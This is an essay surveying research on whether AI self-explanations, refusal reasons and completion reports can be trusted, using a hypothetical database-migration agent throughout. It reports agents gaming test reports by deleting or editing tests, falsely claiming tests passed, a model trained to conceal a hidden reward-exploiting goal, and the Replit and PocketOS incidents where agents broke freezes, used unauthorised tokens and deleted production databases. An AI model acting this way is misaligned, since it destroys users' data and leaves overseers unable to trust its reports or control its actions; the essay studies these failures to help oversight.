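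*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models are better at editing a text just enough to reverse their own judgment of it. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, where models judged whether a film review was positive, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

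This seems to conflict with the earlier study by Kalyvas and colleagues, which found no clear link between general ability and success. But they mainly counted whether edits reversed the judgment, which the models could nearly always do if they were free to make large changes. They also measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but not how it compared with the smallest edit that would have worked. A model that knows English can reverse its verdict on a film review by changing "terrible" to "great", even if it knows nothing about itself.

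Their most useful result for overseers is that the wording of the request affected how well the explanations reflected the model. When the researchers had a model first identify the evidence behind its judgment and then edit that evidence, the edits became smaller and matched the passages that people had marked as important, so the explanations looked better to a human reader. But the edits also reversed the model's judgment less often, which made the explanations worse guides to the model.

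### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

Some researchers think hint tests make self-explanations look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests work only when models fall for hints, which stronger models do less often. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

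Their alternative resembles Hong and Roth's prediction test. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes/no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case from the same dataset, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

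$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain", and Acc is the predictors' accuracy. If the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate.

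Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers of deaths it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who took the stated principle as the whole reason would have predicted that it would go straight again.

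A model's explanation can improve predictions of its behavior even if the model doesn't know its own reasons, since a sensible outsider might have guessed them. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the improvement in predictions.

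### Whether models can observe their own processing

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for it by altering the internal activity of Claude models. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was doing something else. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

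Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing how a model explains its actions. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's replies and then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity before the word, the model said it had meant to write it. The model apparently uses its earlier internal states to judge whether an output was intentional, and researchers can make it answer wrongly by changing those states. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

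Later studies suggest simpler explanations for some results of this kind. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used ordinary prompts to push four open-weight models towards a concept, without altering their internal activity. The models often reported an injection anyway, so they may notice only that something is unusual. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open-weight models whether their computation had been altered. None did better than chance, although the information was present inside them.

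Even a correct report may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained version of OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity reached 98.3% early in training, when the model itself was still guessing. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The model may therefore find the altered sentence by using a signal that is easy to read, and its success does not imply that it can observe the rest of its computation.

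A model that can tell which considerations decided its choice is more useful to the operator than one that can notice an injected thought. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to weigh attributes in particular ways when making decisions, and found that the models could report those weights accurately. Further training improved their reports, including reports about other complex decisions. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing each decision as they made it. Recalled facts would be good enough for the operator, as long as they were right and still applied on the night of the migration.

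The wider evidence is divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave, though success on one task does not reliably carry over to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, calls the results "mixed".

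### Training models to explain themselves

Training can improve self-explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations did so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them, even when the other model was more capable.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to disclose what influenced their answers. They rewarded each model for mentioning an inserted detail when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between a detail's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of insertion. Some of it may also be misleading, because the researchers worked out before training which details were influential, and training may have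 changed the models' decisions to fit their explanations.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained the models only to say yes or no when asked whether a detail had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when they had to explain an answer, they often still said the detail had not affected it. So an operator who asks "Did the freeze affect your decision?" may get a better answer than one who asks "Why did you not run it?", at least from a model trained this way.

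Training can also produce reports that are right for the wrong reason. Suppose that in all of an agent's training examples, servers under a freeze also had old backups. The agent could learn to say "because of the backup" whenever a freeze stopped it, and nobody would notice until a server had a freeze and a fresh backup. Tang, Kim and colleagues call this "causal bypass" in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). They found that ordinary training on self-reports leads to it, and they got more accurate reports by changing the value that a model had to report and training it to report the new one.

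### Why an omission need not be deceit

An overseer who discovers that an agent left out a real cause may be wrong to suspect it of hiding something. In the addition example, the model seems to have had no access to the method it used, and it had learned how people usually explain addition. An agent that skips a migration may likewise cite the backup because that is what a careful engineer would say.

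People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of themselves. In experiments Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

Lack of access does not explain every omission, however. In more than half of the cases where models followed a misleading hint, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer, even though a model can read its trace while it writes the answer. Young suspects that these omissions are a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. If rewards depend only on the answer, a model may learn to leave the hint out of the answer, where it might look suspicious, but keep using it in the trace. The overseer would then be as badly informed as if the model had meant to deceive.

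A model can also conceal its reasons. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that scored its outputs. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when they asked directly, although Anthropic reports that they could find signs of it inside the model. An operator who sees only an agent's answer cannot tell whether the agent is concealing why it stopped or does not know.

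## How explanations of refusals are misread

An agent can also decline a task while the request is still open. For example, an agent asked to run a migration might reply, "I can't run this migration." The operator will want to know whether the agent is able to run it and what would make it agree. The reply may not help with either question, even though it seems to answer the first and hint at the second.

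### What "I can't" may mean

People say "I can't" when they lack the ability to do something, when a rule forbids it, and when they have chosen not to. Each meaning gives the operator different information.

| Meaning | In the migration example | What it shows about capability | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent has no password for the server | The agent cannot do it at present | Giving it the password |
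| Prohibition | The server is under a freeze | Nothing, since the agent may have full access | Lifting the freeze |
| Unwillingness | The agent judges the risk of losing data too high | Nothing, for the same reason | Reducing the risk |

The most dangerous mistake is probably to take a prohibition for an inability. Suppose an agent has the password to a production database, and only an instruction keeps it from running a migration. The agent says "I can't run this migration," and a security reviewer records that it has no access to the database. If someone later removes the instruction, nothing will stop the agent. Researchers who test whether a model could help with a cyberattack face the same problem. If the model would refuse in the same words whether or not it had the skill, its refusal is no evidence either way.

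When an assistant says "I can't", it is often describing a real limit. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that 138 of 450 conversations (30.7%) contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to". The rate was 62.9% when users wanted something other than text, such as an image, and 25.3% when they expected the assistant to use the internet. Some assistants went along with impossible requests, for example by linking to pictures they claimed to have made, so the absence of "I can't" is also poor evidence that an assistant can do what was asked.

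Developers have sometimes instructed models to refuse harmful requests by saying they are unable to help. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under that version, the assistant was supposed to give a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request", such as "I can't help with that", without commentary on itself. A model that followed this rule would have said "I can't" about things it was able to do, and would not have mentioned the rule.

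Claims of ignorance raise the same doubt. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models sometimes declined a question about a political figure by saying that they did not know the person. That may be true, but a model without the knowledge could also have made something up, so unusual caution about certain figures may be a sign of censorship. A single reply cannot show which explanation is right, so comparing replies about many figures is more informative. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from other regions. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about an unnamed model whose claimed limits seemed to follow commercial policy, but its evidence is an interpretation of chats with that one model.

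### The reasons models give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted refusals by the reason the model stated. They sent 16 models 200 harmful prompts covering 14 kinds of harm. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and a safety filter blocked another 2%. In the remaining 77%, the model replied but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5.5 classified these replies, and its labels for the stated reason matched human labels in 72 of 77 test cases.

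| Stated reason | Share of refusals | What the model cites | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | The person asking |
| None | 23% | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Policy | 6% | Its rules, guidelines or programming | An outside authority |
| Capacity | 1% | It lacks the tools, access, knowledge or human qualities | The model |

Most of the models gave mainly ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals. The exceptions were three older models that usually gave no reason: GPT-4o (92% of refusals) and two versions of Llama 3.1 (68% and 77%).

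Someone given an ethical reason for a refusal may explain that the purpose is legitimate, while someone given a policy reason may look for a person who can change the policy. But Li and colleagues classified the reasons the models gave, which may differ from what caused the refusals. They also note that policy and ethics overlap, since ethical values shape developers' policies. A model that cites harm may also be following a rule that applies even when the purpose is legitimate.

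When a model gives an ethical reason for refusing a request, the explanation suggests that the model made a moral judgment of its own. It may have done so, or it may have learned to attach moral language to certain kinds of request. A reviewer who counts such refusals as evidence of good values is assuming that the explanation accurately describes why the model refused.

The wording gives readers little reason for doubt, because none of the models hedged a refusal. Apologies have also become rare. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

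An overseer can also miss a refusal. In about 10% of refusals, the reader had to infer that the model was declining, and in 39% the model supplied a safer substitute. Models also sometimes announced a refusal and then did the task, or agreed to the task and then didn't do it. Li and colleagues therefore judged compliance by what a reply delivered, and auditors of agents would be wise to do the same.

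### What people infer from a refusal

Refusing a request on ethical grounds, as in "I won't help, because this would hurt people," suggests that the user wanted to do harm. A manager who reads it in a log may suspect an employee whose harmless question set off a safeguard.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health support and interviewed 16 of them: six users and ten mental health professionals. Users often took a refusal less as a literal statement than as a sign of whether they had done something wrong. One user mentioned getting more tired from alcohol with age, and felt that the model was no longer on their side when it replied that it could not give medical advice.

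Several users preferred wording that blamed the system. One praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording is kinder than calling a message inappropriate, but if a rule blocked the topic, it makes a prohibition sound like an inability. The same user preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because they made it clear that something in the message had triggered a safeguard. The interviews included too few users to show how common these reactions are.

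Refusals might also affect how people judge the answers a system does give. A speaker who follows Grice's maxim of Quality doesn't make claims without good grounds, so a listener who sees the speaker decline some questions has a reason to trust the answers to the others. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this inference in an experiment with 599 people in the United States. Each participant saw an AI system respond to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group. Half of the answers it gave were true and half were false.

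In some groups, a refusal said only that the system was unable to answer. In others, it added that the system had not found enough relevant information, or had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

| Number of refusals | Satisfaction with unexplained refusals | Satisfaction with explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
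| Four of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The increase in the second row was small enough to be due to chance. People were more satisfied even with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. If developers train models on such ratings, the models may learn to guess in cases where they should decline to answer.

Participants did not rate the system's answers as more accurate, or the system as more confident in them, when it sometimes refused to answer. They were right not to, because half of the answers were false however often it refused. They may have noticed this, or they may never have considered that a system that refuses some questions might be more reliable on the ones it answers. The result therefore doesn't show how people would treat a system that declined the questions it was likely to get wrong.

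Nahar and colleagues wrote the two explanations themselves, so neither described anything that had happened inside a model. The explanations still made occasional refusals more satisfying, and it made no difference which one people saw. Yet the two reasons call for different responses, since someone could supply missing information but would have to resolve a conflict between sources. A satisfying explanation may therefore do little to show people what to do next.

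### Whether the stated reason caused the refusal

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that writes no reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse before its first word. Any reason it states therefore comes after the decision, which is one reason to doubt the explanation. In four open reasoning models, they found that the trace does affect the decision, since the outcome varied much less between runs when they fixed a particular trace. The reason in the visible reply may still differ from the one in the trace.

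A more direct test is to remove the obstacle a model names and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with rejected answers to quiz questions. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a film from short profiles. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. When the added sentence was irrelevant but of similar length, the model kept its original choice. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the model's choice in this case.

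The results were mixed. In 387 cases from three small models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (plausible range 1.5 to 8.3). Rastogi did not find a reliable effect in three other models, or when the original three chose among six options instead of four.

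In Rastogi's tests with six options, irrelevant sentences changed the model's choice more often when added to the option it had criticised than to one it had not mentioned. So if an agent changes its choice after the operator fixes the stated problem, the operator should also check whether an irrelevant change would have had the same effect.

About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Models made such complaints in 72.5% of cases when asked for a reason and 20.8% when not asked, but asking did not make the complaints more accurate. An operator who presses a refusing agent for a reason will probably get one, and should check that the stated obstacle exists before acting on it.

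Researchers seem not to have run the same test on refused requests, but they have varied requests to find out what triggers refusals without relying on the models' stated reasons. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested Chinese models with prompts about collective action that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign country or a place with a fictional name. Any consistent difference in refusals must therefore come from the place. The paper also found that counting only explicit refusals would understate how often the models fail to comply in Chinese.

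A second refusal would be ambiguous, as in the earlier freeze example, because the stated reason may have been either false or one of two true reasons.

### When a true reason is not enough

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this second possibility in explanations of denied requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact alone makes the family ineligible.

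Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, was given the rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets were too high, and that this ruled out admission "regardless of other qualifying factors". The phrase suggests that the family qualified in other respects. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the agency would turn it down again, this time because of the home. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that took it to be complete would have wasted the effort of reducing its assets.

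A simple condition determines when one true reason is enough. Call a set of facts a sufficient reason if those facts guarantee the denial whatever else is true, and none of them is superfluous. Some facts define what the person is asking for. Since changing them would mean making a different request, we hold them fixed and leave them out of the sets. Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the resulting sufficient reasons, and let $C$ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that we hold fixed. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

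$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the denial. Otherwise, all the facts in some sufficient reason stay the same and still guarantee a denial. When the explanation does cite a fact from each, the uncited facts alone don't guarantee a denial, so some change to the cited facts would avoid it.

An explanation citing only $R_1$ is therefore enough exactly when $R_1$ shares a fact with every other sufficient reason. In the housing case, $R_1 = \{\text{assets}\}$ and $R_2 = \{\text{home}\}$ share no facts, so citing only one of them is not enough.

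The migration example shows why the person's goal matters. Suppose the agent declines to migrate a production database if the backup is old or a freeze is in effect, and both are true. The sufficient reasons for declining are {production, old backup} and {production, freeze}. An operator who heard only the first could still get the agent to agree by switching to a test database. But the operator wants to migrate the production database, so the reasons reduce to {old backup} and {freeze}, and the operator needs to hear about both.

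Arunkumar V drew 420 cases from seven rule systems covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to software. In six systems, no single true reason was enough in at least 95% of denials with several reasons. In the seventh, any one reason was enough because all the reasons shared a fact about the person's role. These figures weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how often real applicants face several obstacles.

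### Why checking for truth misses the problem

Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. One score recorded whether an explanation named a rule that had really applied, to test whether this could distinguish explanations that could lead to a reversal from those that could not.

The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation of the first kind scores higher than one of the second, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The check scored 0.49 on denials with several reasons. On denials with only one reason, it scored 0.93 for the smaller open models, so a developer who tried it on simple cases would think it worked.

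Models acting as judges had the same trouble when asked whether the explanations were true. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Arunkumar V also asked them whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. The table shows the AUROC for each question.

| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? |
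|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The second question worked much better for the first two judges, though a developer would need cases with known answers to find out which judges can answer it correctly. An operator can ask a refusing agent the same question, "If I fix this, will you go ahead?", and then test the agent's prediction.

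### Asking for every reason

The default prompt specified an explanation of two to four sentences for an audit log. The next table shows how often the explanations could lead to a reversal when a denial had several reasons.

| Models | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
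| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |

The frontier models did well overall, but their average fell to 84% when a denial had four or more separate reasons. Four of the open models improved from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned before answering.

Adding a sentence that asked for every rule or missing permission behind the denial also raised the success rate, by 14 to 61 percentage points for 14 of the 15 open models. The other open model and the frontier models had little room to improve. With this prompt, the smaller open models succeeded 90% of the time when there were two reasons, but still only 43% when there were four or more. Their explanations also became longer, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of the facts they cited were irrelevant.

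Asking three small models to say exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. Asking them to address the person instead of the audit log helped more, but mostly because that prompt had no length limit. Brevity seems to be a large part of the problem, as in the earlier example of an agent that saves words by leaving out its second reason.

Even these rates are generous, because an explanation counts as a success if some change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, even if it doesn't say which change. When the three small models had to propose specific changes, only 17% to 21% of their explanations contained advice that would have worked.

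These models all explained refusals made by a separate program, whose rules they could usually read, rather than their own. The condition for when one reason is enough still applies to a model's own refusals, because it depends only on which facts guarantee the outcome. Checking only whether an explanation is true also remains a weak test, for the same reason.

The success rates do not carry over to a model explaining its own refusal, because it has no complete list of its reasons to consult. Without the list of rules, even the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. Asking an agent for every reason behind its refusal may therefore produce guesses alongside real reasons. Gema and colleagues asked models more broadly to disclose how each source had shaped their answers, with mixed results.

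Written rules can partly get around this. If the agent works under instructions such as a freeze, the operator can give those instructions to a second model and ask which ones apply. The answer would list the rules that should have stopped the agent, which are useful to check before trying again, though something else may have stopped it.

### What developers' published rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. The passage on declining, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lets Claude withhold its reasons if that seems prudent. But Claude should be open about not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If it does only part of a task, it should make that clear, and it must not deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best.

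The constitution also tells Claude not to create false impressions on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing. This would cover an agent that says "I can't" to make the operator think it has no access. It would not cover an agent that names the old backup and omits the freeze without meaning to mislead, although the operator may end up with the same false belief. Anthropic adds that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

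OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Read strictly, this forbids a model from saying it can't do something when the real obstacle is a rule. It also seems to require a model to say so when it is unsure why it refused. The definition is less clear on whether a true but incomplete reason would count as untruthful.

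The revision dropped much of the older style guidance, so the earlier formula for one-sentence refusals may no longer describe what OpenAI wants. But the changes may be modest in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

### Whether a model should give its reasons

One argument for withholding reasons is that they can help an attacker. An explanation that helps honest applicants correct their applications also shows dishonest ones what to fake. Arunkumar V notes that disclosing every reason for an access-control denial reveals more of the policy and makes it easier to probe. Someone who learns that a model refused a harmful request because of one phrase can reword the request.

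Another argument for refusing without giving a reason is that a model may be unable to explain accurately why it refused. Leaving out the reason at least avoids giving a false one, and it spares the user a moral accusation that may be undeserved.

When a model refuses without giving a reason, readers still draw conclusions. They may decide that it lacks the ability, or that they have done something wrong. A bare refusal also makes it hard for an operator to find a faulty rule that is blocking legitimate work. Partial explanations can also do serious harm to honest applicants for benefits. Someone who is told about only one of three obstacles may fix it, apply again and lose more weeks of benefits because of the other two. Arunkumar V concludes that explanations of benefit decisions should name every reason, or at least say that more than one applies.

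The second option is useful in many settings besides benefits. It prevents the exhaustive reading without revealing the remaining reasons, so an agent could use it even with someone it has grounds to distrust. An operator with authority over the system has a much stronger claim to the details. The migration agent could tell that operator, "I have access, but my instructions don't allow this. The old backup is one obstacle, and there is at least one more." The agent might be wrong about its obstacles, but the operator would know to look for a second one before making a new backup and trying again.

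## How explanations of actions and errors are misread

After an agent has acted, an overseer's question can be a complaint as well as a request for information. Suppose the migration agent ran the script despite the old backup, and the company lost a day of orders. The operator asks, "Why did you run it?" The operator may want to find the cause, but the agent may answer as if the question were only a complaint.

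### Why-questions as reproaches

In *Soliciting Accounts With Why-Interrogatives in Conversation*, Bolden and Robinson (2011) used conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk, to examine questions such as "Why did you do that?" They called these questions "Janus-faced". Such a question treats the other person as knowing something the questioner does not. It also shows that the questioner already knows something about what happened, and often suggests that the conduct needs defending.

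An agent that responds to the reproach might write, "I'm sorry. I should have checked the backup first." This suits a complaint, but it also sounds like a causal explanation. The operator will probably infer that the agent could have checked the backup but overlooked it. However, the reply would be just as true if nobody had told the agent to check, or if it had no access to the backup records. The operator would need to add an instruction in the first case and grant access in the second, but can't tell from the apology which fix is needed. This misreading can occur even when the agent and operator have the same foil in mind, because they differ about what the question is for.

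### Concessions under challenge

Models often concede in words without changing their position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions, then challenged each answer using templates that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", regardless of whether the answer was right. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14, classified all 32,340 replies. The answering model validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologising or praising the objection, and openly pushed back in only 2%, yet it kept its original claim in 65%.

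Models kept the claim in 58.7% of replies with an explicit apology and 68.1% of those without one. Seeing an apology therefore raised the probability that the model had changed its claim only from 35% overall to about 41%. Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mildly worded challenges and 42.4% of replies to strongly worded ones. These shares are uncertain because two human coders often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or softened it.

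The challenge closest to an operator's reproach was an accusation of harm, such as "That advice could cause real harm." In response, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 19.9 points more often. An overseer who knows how one model responds to blame can't assume that another will respond the same way.

Some models change their answers when challenged, even if the user offers no evidence. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and explicit pressure towards a false claim changed between 15% and 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without evidence lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. If the same is true when models explain their actions, an operator who asks "Are you sure that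 was the reason?" may get a new reason that is no better than the first.

This tendency to give way seems to come largely from the later stages of training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly kept their answers before those stages, while the released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been unsure of.

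The length of the reply may also matter. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B gave up 38.7% of its right answers when its reply hit a 1,024-token limit, and 12.4% when it finished within the limit. Part of this gap may arise because harder questions produce longer replies.

A concession can also conflict with the model's own reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose traces stayed correct through eight turns of pressure while their final answers became wrong. An overseer who saw only the answer would think the model had changed its mind.

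In all these experiments, models were challenged on their answers to questions, not on their explanations of why they acted. An explanation of reasons is harder to check than a quiz answer, so models would probably abandon it at least as readily. If an operator asks "You ignored the warning, didn't you?", a "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

When a question contains no accusation, models may instead be biased toward defending the action. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) had three older models explain another system's actions, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. They described the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following a forecast. An overseer may therefore get either a defence of an action or a confession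 that the same action was wrong, depending on how they word the question.

### What "all tests pass" implies

Overseers also rely on reports that an agent gives when it finishes a task. Suppose the agent rewrites the migration script and reports, "All tests pass." Let $T$ be a set of tests and $c$ a version of the code. The report then states that

$$\text{pass}(t, c) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

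The words do not specify $T$ or $c$. The operator assumes that $T$ contains every relevant test, as its author wrote it, and that $c$ is the script the company is about to run. These assumptions are implicatures of relevance and quantity, because a cooperative engineer who reported results for an earlier draft, or for only a few easy tests, would say so.

| What the operator infers | How it can be false while the report is true | Where to look |
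|---|---|---|
| The tests cover what matters | No test checks whether customer records survive the migration | The list of tests |
| Every relevant test ran | The agent ran 12 quick tests and left out three slow ones | The count of skipped tests |
| The tests are unmodified | The agent lowered the expected number of records from 10,000 to 9,400 | The change history of the test files |
| The tests ran on the final code | The agent edited the script again after the last run | The version named in the test log |
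| The script works on other data | The script recognises the test data and returns the expected result | A run on new data |

An agent can make the report "all tests pass" easier to satisfy by deleting a failing test, because this removes a member of $T$, the set of tests. If the agent deleted every test, the formula would be true because $T$ would be empty, but nobody would take "all tests pass" to mean that there were no tests.

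Some reports are false. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said an agent had claimed his unit tests passed when they had not. He discovered this when a later process failed. Reading the test log would have exposed this false report but not the modified test in the table, which the log would correctly show as passing.

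Developers are trying to get models to disclose such things. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The model produces a second output, the confession, which OpenAI rewards only for honesty. An agent trained this way might add, "I changed the expected number of records to make one test pass," which would cancel the operator's inference that the tests were unmodified.

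### The Replit database deletion

Lemkin's complaint about the tests was part of a larger incident. In July 2025 he was building an app for his company, SaaStr, with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When he questioned the agent, it said that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when database queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". According to Tom's Hardware, it rated the damage 95 out of 100 when asked.

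The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports.

The word "panicked" suggests a single lapse, since people who panic usually act out of character, but Lemkin had already complained that the agent was inventing data and reports to cover up bugs. The apology suggests that the agent had learned a lesson, but on 20 July it broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin posted that freezes were impossible to enforce.

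Panic also sounds like a known cause, but it doesn't identify anything to fix. SaaStr later described more useful causes. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and the platform could not enforce a freeze. The agent also had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes "any database changes", so the agent may have been wrong about recovery because it lacked this information. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, giving the agent access to the documentation and working on a mode for planning without changing code.

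Lemkin drew a stronger conclusion about the agent's intentions. "It finally admitted it lied on purpose," he said in a video quoted in the AI Incident Database. The word "finally" suggests that he had pressed for the admission. Models often concede under pressure, so the admission is poor evidence that the agent intended to deceive him, although its reports were still false.

Most of this evidence comes from Lemkin, his company and Replit, not from an independent investigation. The rollback is the strongest evidence because it either restored the data or did not. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. The agent might well have withdrawn the claim if challenged, but it might have done so even if the data had been gone, so a challenge would not have settled the question as trying the rollback did.

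### The PocketOS database deletion

A similar deletion in April 2026 produced a more detailed confession. Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, where developers try out changes. After a problem with its credentials, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This removed the live database in nine seconds.

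Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the production database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked or read Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* likewise reported that the agent had admitted breaking every safety rule.

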